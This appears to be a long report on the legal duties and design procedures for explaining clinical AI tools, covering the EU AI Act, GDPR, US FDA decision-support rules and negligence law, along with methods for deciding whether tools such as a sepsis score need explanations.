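The law may limit a team's freedom to leave out explanations. Some rules require developers to describe a tool as a whole, including what it is for, how accurate it is and where it fails. Others give a person the right to an explanation of one decision. In the European Union and the United States, the duties on developers of clinical AI tools are mostly of the first kind. The few rights to an explanation of a single decision mainly bind the hospital that used the tool, though the hospital may need information from the developer to provide one.

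### How a medical tool becomes high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its main transparency duties on "high-risk" systems. Only some AI tools in healthcare are high-risk under the Act, although the FUTURE-AI guideline treats them all that way.

*Article 6* of the Act sets out two ways a tool can be classed as high-risk. Under the first, the tool must be a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and those laws must require a third party to assess the product before sale. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices and laboratory diagnostics. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that only some of the AI systems that are regulated products will qualify.

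Whether medical software needs a third-party assessment depends on its risk class. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or above, and an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it. A commercial sepsis score would therefore be high-risk. Other medical software is in class I, where the manufacturer can usually declare conformity itself. An app that predicts fertile days for a couple trying to conceive may be in this class. A program that only schedules appointments is not normally a medical device.

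A tool that outlines the liver for radiotherapy would also be high-risk because the outline guides the radiation beam, even though this is the standard example of a tool that needs no explanation. High-risk status depends on the harm a tool could do, not on whether its user can check the output by eye.

The second route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The few that concern health include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, pricing health insurance, classifying emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. A listed system can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to systems that profile people, and a tool that scores individual patients would probably be one of them.

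### Interpretable outputs and human oversight

Under *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, such as a hospital, and the provider is the company that develops it or has it developed and puts it on the market. The provider has to supply instructions that cover, among other things:

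- the intended purpose
- the accuracy the provider found in testing, and the circumstances that could change it
- foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
- performance for particular groups, when appropriate
- the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, "where applicable"

Nearly all of this describes the system as a whole. For the sepsis tool, the instructions might say that a score of 40% refers to the risk over the next 24 hours, that the developer tested the score on adult wards, and that it is less accurate for patients who have had surgery.

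Article 13 is better read as allowing a provider to comply without local explanations if the hospital can understand what the output means and when to use it. The words "where applicable" support this reading because they imply that some high-risk systems will have no means of explaining an output. Someone could still argue that a doctor can't "interpret" a score without knowing the reasons for it, which would make local explanations mandatory. No court has settled the point, and a provider whose output makes little sense without reasons would be in a weaker position.

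*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for decisions that people will take.

A warning in a training course might be enough to make staff aware, even if it doesn't change what they do. But Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective and to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health. If a provider's own tests showed that an explanation made doctors accept more wrong advice, it would struggle to present that explanation as an oversight measure. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what to take into account, so it does not require anyone to add them.

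### When the EU duties begin, and what may change

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products, including medical devices.

A tool that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. This deadline could apply to tools sold to public hospitals, depending on whether the hospital counts as a public authority.

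The Commission may also narrow these duties before they take effect. The Omnibus requires it to adopt further rules by 2 August 2027 that limit parts of the Act where a product-safety law already gives equal or better protection. Articles 13 and 14 are among the provisions it may limit. Device law already requires instructions that state a device's purpose, performance and remaining risks, so it overlaps a good deal with Article 13. It has no comparable provision on automation bias, which makes Article 14 harder to replace.

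The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make a larger change by revising the medical device laws and amending Annex I of the AI Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. The Omnibus made a similar change for machinery by moving it to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly, but it left medical devices in Section A. If medical devices also moved to Section B, Articles 13 and 14 would bind their manufacturers only to the extent that device law adopted similar requirements.

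A team starting work now could well release its tool after August 2028. Planning for both articles would be sensible, since the instructions and user tests they call for would be useful even if the law changed.

### Rights to an explanation of one decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The right applies only if the person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

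The right under Article 86 covers few medical tools because it applies only to the uses listed in Annex III. A patient whose doctor relied on a high-risk sepsis score on an ordinary ward would have no claim, since the score is high-risk only as a medical device. A patient might have a claim if an emergency department moved them to the back of the queue on the advice of a triage tool. A caller might also have one if a dispatcher based a decision about their call on the output of a system like the Copenhagen cardiac arrest alert.

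Article 86 requires the hospital or ambulance service, not the developer, to explain the decision, which is different from explaining the model's arithmetic. A hospital might say that the tool rated the patient as low priority because of normal vital signs, and that a nurse reviewed the rating and agreed. Even this explanation requires a record of the tool's inputs and output, and some idea of which inputs mattered. The developer of an emergency triage tool therefore has a practical reason to supply local explanations.

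The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to an unofficial copy of the text (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a patient could enforce the right to an explanation before then.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides such a right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to refer mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must provide this information.

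The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as poor. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central requirement, to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

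The word "actually" matters to anyone planning to use post hoc explanations, because a plausible account that did not match how the system reached its result would not meet this standard. Faithfulness is therefore a legal as well as a technical matter, at least for decisions within the GDPR's scope.

The Court did not require the company to disclose its algorithm. A complex formula would not be concise or intelligible to most people. The judgment suggests that it could be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

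Most clinical tools fall outside this rule because a clinician makes the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the underlying provision covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It doesn't cover a doctor who weighs the sepsis score against her examination, but it would probably cover a system that automatically rejected referrals below a certain score.

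The Court's earlier SCHUFA judgment, from 2023, makes that boundary less secure. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. No one knows whether courts would extend this reasoning to medicine. If they did, a hospital whose doctors almost always followed a score might have to explain it to patients, even though a doctor signed every decision.

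### Decision-support software in the United States

American law instead allows developers to avoid medical device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of their software's recommendations. Congress created this exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) from the FDA, the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices.

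Two law firms' briefings, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), set out the four statutory criteria. The software has to meet all of them:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic devices, or similar patterns.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information.
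3. It is intended to support or advise a healthcare professional on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to enable the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them for a decision about an individual patient.

The tool that outlines the liver fails the first criterion because it analyses a scan, and adding an explanation could not change that. A tool that advises patients directly fails the third. Explanations can therefore affect a product's legal status mainly when the product advises clinicians based on records, such as diagnoses, medication lists and laboratory results.

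For those products, the fourth criterion calls for both global and local information. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends stating the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and explaining in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A briefing in the National Law Review adds that the software should give relevant information about the patient and show what is known and unknown. For example, it might show that a blood result was missing when it calculated a risk.

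These items do not include a breakdown of how each input contributed to the score. But the statute refers to the basis for the recommendation, and a doctor can hardly review that basis if the software displays only a number and a general description. A post hoc explanation might help, but if it is unfaithful, the doctor would be reviewing a different basis from the one the software used. An interpretable model fits the criterion more naturally because the calculation itself is the basis for the recommendation.

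The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software dates from 6 January 2026 and replaced a 2022 version. Hardian Health, a consultancy, reports in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* that the FDA now more clearly permits software that gives a single recommendation rather than a list of options. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the revision without seeking public comment. They add that the guidance never specifically mentions artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

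Urgency remains a problem for developers. According to another briefing in the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the language that automatically excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion, but it will now consider urgency and the degree of automation under the fourth. That is reasonable, because a doctor with two minutes to decide may have no time to review anything. A sepsis warning could therefore remain a regulated device even if it comes with a good explanation.

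The test depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, not on whether doctors actually review the basis for its recommendations before acting. Software that doesn't explain its recommendations can fail the test and still be legal, because the developer can accept device regulation and seek clearance or approval from the FDA. The statute therefore doesn't require an explanation, though providing one may spare some developers that process.

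### Descriptions of tools in health records

A separate set of American rules covers predictive tools inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for health record software. The programme is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to another article in the National Law Review.

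Under a rule known as HTI-1, developers who supply predictive tools as part of certified software have had to provide "source attributes" since the end of 2024. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health information association HIMSS, lists these as the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training and test data, its developer and its source of funding. All of this information is global, describing the tool as a whole, and users must be able to reach a plain-language description of it from within the software.

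The duty may soon end. ONC has proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would "fully remove" these requirements, often called AI model cards (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal. HTI-5 was still a proposal in late August 2026, so the duty still applied then.

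If the rule were removed, the information would be just as useful to a hospital choosing between tools. Hospitals could still demand it in their contracts, although a small clinic has less bargaining power than a large hospital group.

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA also issued joint, non-binding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The qualifier "when available" allows for black-box tools. The regulators ask manufacturers to consider who needs the information, which may include patients as well as clinicians, and when they need it.

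### Defending a decision in negligence

A clinician can defend a decision against a negligence claim without an explanation from the tool. The patient must show that the clinician's conduct fell below the standard of care and caused harm. In England, the usual test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. American states word their standards differently but also judge the clinician's conduct against what competent practitioners would do.

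Suppose a doctor gives antibiotics after seeing the 40% sepsis score, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction. She can point to her own findings, such as low blood pressure and confusion, and to evidence that the score performs well on wards like hers. She can also show that she checked the patient's record for allergies. She doesn't need to know why the model produced 40% rather than 30% to do any of this. The logical basis that *Bolitho* requires can come from validation and clinical findings, much as it can for a drug whose mechanism is uncertain.

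Her position would be much worse if she had followed the score despite clear signs that it was wrong, or used it on children when the instructions limited it to adults. An explanation wouldn't protect her in either case. She could also be negligent if she ignored good advice that competent colleagues would have acted on.

When seeking consent, doctors in the United Kingdom must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives (*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, 2015). This duty concerns the treatment, so a doctor can usually meet it without describing how a model works. It is less clear whether she must mention that she used AI. Courts have seldom had to apply any of these tests to AI advice, and a practice that is acceptable now could fall below the standard once better tools or evidence are common.

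### The rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it binds | Information it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 (medical devices from August 2028) | Providers of high-risk tools | Global; local only where the tool offers it |
| AI Act, Article 14 (same date) | Providers of high-risk tools | Global, on capacities and limitations |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Hospitals and other deployers of Annex III systems | Local, about the decision |
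| GDPR, Article 15 | Controllers, for solely automated decisions | Local |
| US decision-support test, fourth criterion | Developers who want to avoid device regulation | Global and local |
| US source attributes (ONC proposes removal) | Developers who supply predictive tools in certified health software | Global |
| Joint transparency principles, 2024 | Nobody; advice to manufacturers | Mainly global; the logic when available |
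| Negligence law | Clinicians and their employers | Neither |

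## Procedures for deciding whether a tool needs explanations

The law seldom requires a developer to explain each output, so most teams have to decide for themselves. Several published procedures can help, but they use different information. The FUTURE-AI guideline starts with what users and experts say they need. Other procedures compare a tool with and without explanations, or calculate the need for them from how much experts disagree about the task.

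### The five operations in FUTURE-AI

Lekadir and colleagues divide the decision into five operations and give examples of each:

1. Engage end users, such as clinicians, technicians and patients, in defining the requirements.
2. Specify whether explainability is necessary, as it is for diagnosis but not for the part of a tool that outlines an image.
3. State the objectives, such as understanding the model, aiding diagnostic reasoning or justifying a treatment recommendation.
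4. Choose suitable approaches, such as visual explanations, a ranking of inputs by importance, or counterfactuals, which show what change in the inputs would have changed the output.
5. Adapt the design to each group of users, for instance with heatmaps for clinicians and a ranking of inputs for patients.

The second operation applies to parts of a tool. Software might outline a tumour and then estimate whether it is malignant, so the team should decide separately whether each output needs an explanation.

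This decision is the sixth of ten design tasks in the guideline's chronological plan. By then the team has defined the tool's intended use, inputs and users, and how people will oversee it, for example by inspecting and correcting its output. These earlier answers may be enough to decide whether the tool needs explanations, as they are when the tool produces an outline that someone will check and redraw anyway.

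The procedure gives examples of the answer but no rule for reaching it. Many tools fall between outlining and diagnosis, such as one that sorts scans by urgency. Two teams could carry out all five operations on that tool and reach opposite decisions. It would also be better to state the objectives first, because a team can hardly say whether an explanation is necessary before it has said what the explanation is for.

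### One tool with and without explanations

*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines a single tool, the Copenhagen cardiac arrest alert, in much more depth. Specialists in medicine, computer science and the social sciences, together with two of the people who had initiated the project, assessed the tool in four online workshops of 8 to 29 people. The researchers then wrote two scenarios, one that kept the tool as a black box and one that added explanations. In each, they considered the technology, the people using it and the tool's role in the decision.

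Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls to the Copenhagen emergency line, and dispatchers recognise about three quarters of them. Survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions. When the tool raises an alert, the protocol requires the dispatcher to ask the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The dispatcher then decides whether to give instructions for compressions or dismiss the alert.

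In the black-box scenario, the only justification for using the tool is its performance in randomised trials. Those trials would have to show that it works for every dialect and accent in Denmark, including those of minorities. If the developers couldn't guarantee this, the tool should at least detect speech it can't handle, alert the dispatcher and make no prediction.

This scenario is also circular, because a trial can succeed only if dispatchers act on the alerts, but they have little reason to do so until a trial has succeeded. Amann and colleagues suggest a training module that sets out all the earlier evidence in plain terms, which dispatchers could criticise while the trial is still being designed.

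In the other scenario, the tool highlights the words that contributed most to the alert. A dispatcher might then realise that a remark she had dismissed was important, or see that the tool had reacted to something irrelevant. LIME, a post hoc method, could produce these highlights without access to the model's internals. More specialised methods might need the vendor's cooperation because the model is proprietary. The team would also have to check that the highlights were sound and that dispatchers could take them in during a call.

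From this comparison, the researchers conclude that the value of explanations depends on:

- technical feasibility, meaning whether any method can explain this kind of model
- how well the team has validated the explanations
- the setting, and especially the time available
- the tool's role in the decision
- the main group of users

They classify the tool's role using three categories from the German Data Ethics Committee. In an algorithm-based decision, a person decides with the tool's support. In an algorithm-driven decision, a person still decides, but the tool leaves them little choice. In an algorithm-determined decision, no person is involved. They argue that the unexplained alert is closest to algorithm-driven, because the dispatcher can only follow it or ignore it. On this view, a tool without explanations may no longer count as decision support.

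That conclusion seems too strong for their own example. The dispatcher can ask whether the patient is breathing. If the caller says the patient is sitting up and talking, the dispatcher has a good reason to dismiss the alert without knowing which words triggered it. The argument applies better to a score the user can't check quickly. A team assessing the tool's role should therefore also ask what other evidence the user can get, and how fast.

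Amann and colleagues also claim that nobody would have a valid argument against explanations that were sound, well validated and easy to understand. Yet they cite experimental evidence that users of a transparent model can be less likely to notice its errors, possibly because they have too much information to process. An accurate, clear explanation could therefore still do harm, unless "well validated" includes testing what users do with it.

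Their five criteria are unweighted. For the emergency tool, time pressure is a reason not to give the dispatcher more to read, but the tool's role is a reason to tell her more. They favour explanations here if someone can validate those explanations, but the version with highlights was hypothetical, so they could only predict its benefit.

### Comparing several tools

Only the dispatchers use the Copenhagen tool directly, and it concerns one urgent decision. Hildt used seven themes to compare it with three tools that do provide explanations. The themes include who receives the explanation, the loss of accuracy, automation bias and the patient's values.

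One of these tools classifies brain scans by stage of dementia. Its developers trained three neural networks, each more than 82% accurate, and used LIME to show which regions of the brain had influenced each classification. The regions only partly overlapped between networks, and it isn't known whether the networks or LIME caused the differences. A doctor telling a patient she has early Alzheimer's disease would find it hard to rely on a heatmap that might have looked different with another equally good network. Being technically able to generate explanations with LIME didn't make them fit for this purpose.

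One tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults combines a model trained on patient data with readable rules drawn from British national guidance and interviews with an experienced clinician. It gives a yes or no answer only when the model and the rules agree, and refers all other patients to a senior psychiatrist. Junior clinicians can use the rules to explain a result to the patient. However, the referrals may do more for safety than the rules, because they identify cases that a junior clinician should not settle alone. A team that wants to prevent mistakes should consider an "inconclusive" output as well as an explanation.

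The last tool recommends whether to start, continue or stop a treatment in ethically difficult cases, and shows how much weight it gave to matters such as the patient's autonomy and best interest. Hildt considers an explanation essential because users need to see whether the recommendation fits their own values. But she doubts that anyone can meaningfully automate such decisions, and points out that the conversations needed to fill in the patient's preferences would make the tool unnecessary. Even a good explanation doesn't settle whether to build a tool.

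A team can't reliably predict over-reliance from a description of its tool. Hildt worked from published literature and had no data on how people used the tools. In her summary, she rates the emergency-call tool's danger of automation bias as strong because it is a black box that people use under time pressure, but she acknowledges that the dispatchers mostly disregarded it.

She also suggests that people may want fewer explanations once they have used a tool for a long time and its reliability is established and monitored. If she is right, any decision about explanations made before development should have a review date.

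### Calculating the need from expert disagreement

*The Explanation Necessity for Healthcare AI* (Mamalakis, de Vareilles and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more mechanical procedure. A team asks several people to judge the same cases and measures how much they disagree. The more they disagree, the more explanation the tool needs.

For tasks such as diagnosis, the measure is kappa, written κ, which shows how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

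κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each call 50 of the same 100 scans abnormal, and they agree on 90. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 50. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The Dice coefficient measures agreement between two outlines. It is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas, so it equals 1 when they match exactly. Subtracting κ or the Dice coefficient from 1 gives a measure of disagreement.

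The team measures disagreement once among people with the same level of experience and once among people with different levels. The second figure indicates whether the rules for judging a case are clear enough for novices and experts to apply them the same way. Mamalakis and colleagues recommend two to four people for each measurement and use the results to sort tools into four classes.

| Class | Explanation needed | Disagreement, same experience | Disagreement, different experience |
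|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explainable | None | 0.00–0.05 | 0.00–0.10 |
| Semi-explainable | Local | 0.06–0.15 | 0.11–0.20 |
| Non-explainable | Local and global | 0.16–0.25 | 0.21–0.30 |
| New-patterns discovery | Local and global, also used to look for new disease markers | 0.26–0.40 | 0.31–0.40 |

The names are confusing because a "non-explainable" tool is one that needs a lot of explanation. When disagreement is above 0.40, the researchers suspect mistakes in the judgements or a flawed protocol. They say teams should adapt the thresholds and require higher agreement when a decision is critical for the patient.

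If the two figures point to different classes, an adjudicating expert chooses between them. The team then considers how complex the data are. A single type of scan suggests one of the first two classes, while records over time or a mixture of data types suggest one of the last two. If this conflicts with the class already chosen, the expert decides again.

Suppose a team is building a tool that detects fractures on X-rays. Experts judging the same images reach a κ of 0.96, so their disagreement is 0.04 and the tool needs no explanation. When the team adds novices and doctors with intermediate experience, κ falls to 0.85 and disagreement rises to 0.15, so the tool needs local explanations. The second stage doesn't help, because a single X-ray is compatible with both classes.

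The adjudicator therefore has to decide without a criterion from the scheme. She could reasonably ask who will use the tool. The figure for experts is more relevant if only senior radiologists will use it, but the figure for mixed experience is more relevant if junior doctors will use it at night. A team would have had to make this kind of judgement even without the calculation.

#### Problems with the thresholds

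The thresholds are less exact than they look. If two people judge 100 fracture images and divide them about evenly between the two answers, a κ of 0.85 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.10. The true disagreement could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25, which includes "none", "local" and "local and global", though judging more cases would narrow the range.

Kappa also depends on how common the condition is. In the earlier example, the two doctors agreed on 90 of 100 scans and κ was 0.80. If each had called only 10 scans abnormal and they had still agreed on 90, chance alone would have produced agreement on 82, and κ would have been 0.44. The doctors would still disagree on 10 scans, but disagreement (1 − κ) would rise from 0.20 to 0.56, which is above the top of the scale. A team working on a rare disease could therefore conclude that its task was more contentious than it is.

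A more basic limitation is that the scheme is a perspective with no supporting data. Its thresholds adapt conventional labels, such as "substantial" and "almost perfect" agreement, that researchers devised to describe how consistently people judge. Nobody has shown that these labels also mark the points at which an explanation makes a tool safer.

It is also odd to require the most explanation where experts disagree most. The researchers class the outlining of abdominal organs as self-explainable. They put ovarian cancer, which is hard to detect early, in the last two classes and describe early sepsis diagnosis as similarly complex. If specialists can't agree on which patients have sepsis, a ward doctor has no settled standard for judging the model's explanations. She may accept the ones that match her first impression.

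The scheme has some merit, however, because when experts disagree, the diagnoses used to train and test a model are less dependable, and good accuracy figures are therefore less reassuring. Developers could use a global explanation to check whether the model had learned the habits of one group of doctors. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to explain a model to its developers, but a weaker reason to explain each output to a clinician.

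Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee that the user can check the advice, either. Radiologists might agree almost perfectly about a small collapsed lung that a junior doctor can't see. The scheme also has no step for checking whether a trustworthy explanation is available. It requires local explanations for telling Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing on a brain scan, a task similar to the one in which LIME highlighted different regions for different networks.

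| Procedure | What the team supplies | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE-AI | Intended use, and the views of end users and experts | Five operations, from consultation to design | A decision for each part of the tool, with requirements |
| Scenarios | A detailed account of one tool and its setting | Compare versions with and without explanations | A reasoned judgement on five criteria |
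| Case comparison | Accounts of several tools | Compare them on seven themes | Ratings of what matters for each tool |
| Disagreement scheme | Several people's judgements of the same cases | Two measurements, a check on the data, adjudication | One of four classes |

The scheme is the only one of the four that derives a class from numbers, but it omits most of what the others consider, including the time available and the user's other evidence. Its measurements are still worth making because a team needs to know how far it can trust the diagnoses it uses for training and testing.

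### What users say when researchers ask them

Both FUTURE-AI and the scenario method depend on consulting users. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni et al., 2019) surveyed intensive care and emergency clinicians about explanations. The clinicians saw them mainly as a way to justify their decisions and wanted to know which facts about the patient had influenced the output. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum* (Bienefeld et al., 2023) studied 112 developers and clinicians who were designing explanations for a hospital tool. The developers wanted to make the model interpretable, whereas the clinicians wanted to know whether its output was plausible for the patient. Developers who choose what to explain without consulting clinicians may therefore explain the wrong thing.

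More recent work suggests that clinicians may want something else more than an explanation. In 2021 and 2022, researchers in Toronto interviewed 16 people, nearly all of them doctors, nurses or respiratory therapists in acute care. The researchers described a four-month-old baby on a ventilator and asked whether to remove the breathing tube. They then showed a simulated model's prediction, a 60% chance that the baby would not need the tube again within 48 hours, along with seven displays of information about the model and its prediction.

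The participants most consistently wanted to know how the model had performed with patients in their own unit. They all asked which data it used, and most asked whether it had been trained on data from patients like this baby. Nearly all were interested in how it had calculated the prediction, but many seemed to be curious about this rather than to need it to use the result. A few said they would never accept a black box.

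The researchers put contradictory information into two of the displays. When an explanation conflicted with what participants knew, many assumed that they themselves were wrong, while others relied on their medical knowledge and rejected the explanation. A team that only asked these clinicians what they preferred would have missed this. The study was small and concerned one imaginary patient, so it shows that clinicians sometimes defer in this way, but not how often they would on a ward.

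Another set of interviews shows that people may ask for an explanation they can't use. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about a planned tool for the early detection of cachexia, a dangerous wasting of the body, in people with lung cancer. The tool would use combined PET and CT scans. Seven clinicians said an explanation was essential, and four said it would be nice to have. Several had at first misunderstood the question, and one of them took "explainability" to mean training in how to use the tool.

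The researchers then showed the clinicians an example made with SHAP, a post hoc method that gives each input a share of the output. Most of the clinicians were barely familiar with the features it listed. Only a minority, specialists in nuclear medicine, said they could make meaningful use of it. It was not useful to the clinicians who treat these patients and would have to explain an alert to them or decide what to do about it.

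Some of the answers suggested that an explanation might not be needed. One clinician wanted an explanation to check whether she had entered the wrong weight. The tool could meet that need by displaying the weight. Another said that the reasons for an alert wouldn't change what he did next, so he could probably do without them.

A design team should ask users what they would do with an explanation, then give them a mock-up and some cases to work through. The mock-up should include features the model is likely to use, because a list of familiar blood results will seem more useful than the statistical features a scan-based model may produce.

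### A combined procedure for two tools

The published procedures fit together fairly well if a team uses each for what it does best. One way to combine them is to:

1. List each output, who acts on it, how much time they have and what harm a mistake could do.
2. Write down how the user could check the output without an explanation.
3. State what an explanation would be for and who would receive it. Drop any purpose that something simpler would serve.
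4. Measure expert disagreement, mainly to learn how far the team can trust its training and test data.
5. Find out whether a sound method exists for this kind of model, and try a mock-up on the intended users.
6. Record the decision, the legal duties that affect it and the findings that would reopen it.

The liver-outlining tool and the sepsis score show how this works. The measurements below are invented for illustration.

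#### The liver outline

A serious mistake could send radiation into healthy tissue, but the person who checks the outline before treatment can see the scan and has time to correct any errors.

The team considers a heatmap for the clinician checking the tool's outline. Its only purpose would be to help her find mistakes, and the scan already does that better. Some edges are hard to see, such as where the liver lies against tissue of a similar shade. A heatmap might show that the model had focused on the same blurred edge, but it wouldn't show her where the line belongs. Marking the stretches where the model is uncertain would be more useful. This would follow FUTURE-AI's separate recommendation to give users calibrated estimates of uncertainty, meaning estimates that match how often the tool is wrong.

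Four experts outline the same livers with an average Dice coefficient of 0.96, and people with different levels of experience reach 0.93. Disagreement is 0.04 and 0.07, so both figures fall in the class that needs no explanation. In this case the calculation and the practical reasoning agree. A mock-up confirms that users can correct the line quickly and that they look at the marked stretches first. The team writes:

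> The tool will not explain its outlines to users, who can check each outline against the scan and redraw it. The screen will mark uncertain stretches of each outline, and the tool will warn users about scans unlike those it was trained on, such as scans taken after liver surgery. Developers may use heatmaps to investigate faults. The instructions will describe the tool's accuracy and limits, as the law requires. The team will reconsider if the tool starts to outline tumours, if experts disagree more about a new type of scan, or if users approve bad outlines in testing.

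#### The sepsis score

A ward doctor may have only minutes to act on the score and can't check it directly. A missed case can be fatal, and unnecessary antibiotics have side effects.

An explanation could have two purposes here. Developers and the hospital's safety staff need a global explanation, one that covers the whole model, to look for faults in it. The doctor on the ward doesn't need that, but she does need to recognise a misleading input, such as a lactate raised by a seizure, so she should see the inputs and have some idea of which ones raised the score.

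Specialists who review the same patient records agree on which patients had sepsis with a κ of 0.72, and reviewers with different levels of experience agree with a κ of 0.66. Disagreement (1 − κ) is therefore 0.28 and 0.34, and both values fall in the class that needs the most explanation. The team takes this as a reason to examine the model closely with global methods, but not to give the doctor a long list of factors, because she would have no agreed standard for judging them. The disagreement also means that the team must improve its test data, for example by having a panel settle the disputed cases.

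The inputs are mostly vital signs and blood results, so an interpretable model may lose little accuracy. The team will therefore build one alongside a black-box model and compare the two.

In a mock-up, doctors use a short display of familiar inputs to spot an old lactate result and a wrongly entered blood pressure. They ignore a longer version with 20 factors. A few also become more confident in a score that the team knows to be wrong, so the team treats the short display as provisional. It writes:

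> The team will use an interpretable model unless a black box proves clearly more accurate on local data. The ward screen will show the score, the readings behind it with their times, any missing readings, and the three inputs that raised the score most. It will also show how the score has performed on that ward. Developers and safety staff will receive a global explanation. Before release, the team will compare doctors who see the three inputs with doctors who don't, using cases that include wrong scores. If the inputs lead doctors to accept more wrong scores without helping them enough in other cases, the team will remove them and keep the readings. The team will review the decision after a year of use.

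## Describing how the whole model behaves

The sepsis team has decided that its developers and safety staff need a global explanation. They can read one directly from an interpretable model, but for a black box they have to estimate it with a post hoc method. Both kinds of explanation can reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show, but both can mislead when inputs overlap, as clinical measurements usually do.

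### How to read an additive model

For tables of clinical data, a common interpretable choice is the generalized additive model. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

log-odds of the outcome = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(lactate) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f is a curve fitted to past cases. Log-odds are another way of writing a risk. A risk of 10% means odds of 10 to 90, or about 0.11, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 0.11, about −2.2. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Logistic regression, the traditional method, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

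In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted an additive model to data on pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. The model's curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the baseline risk of death is 10% and a patient's other inputs add up to zero, the model predicts a risk of about 14% at age 86 and about 8% at age 40.

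The curve jumps at ages 67 and 86 and drops after 100, but these finer details need more careful interpretation. Caruana and colleagues think the drop is probably an artefact, because the dataset has very few patients that old and the error bars there are wide. They suggest the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in insurance. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana warned that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects.

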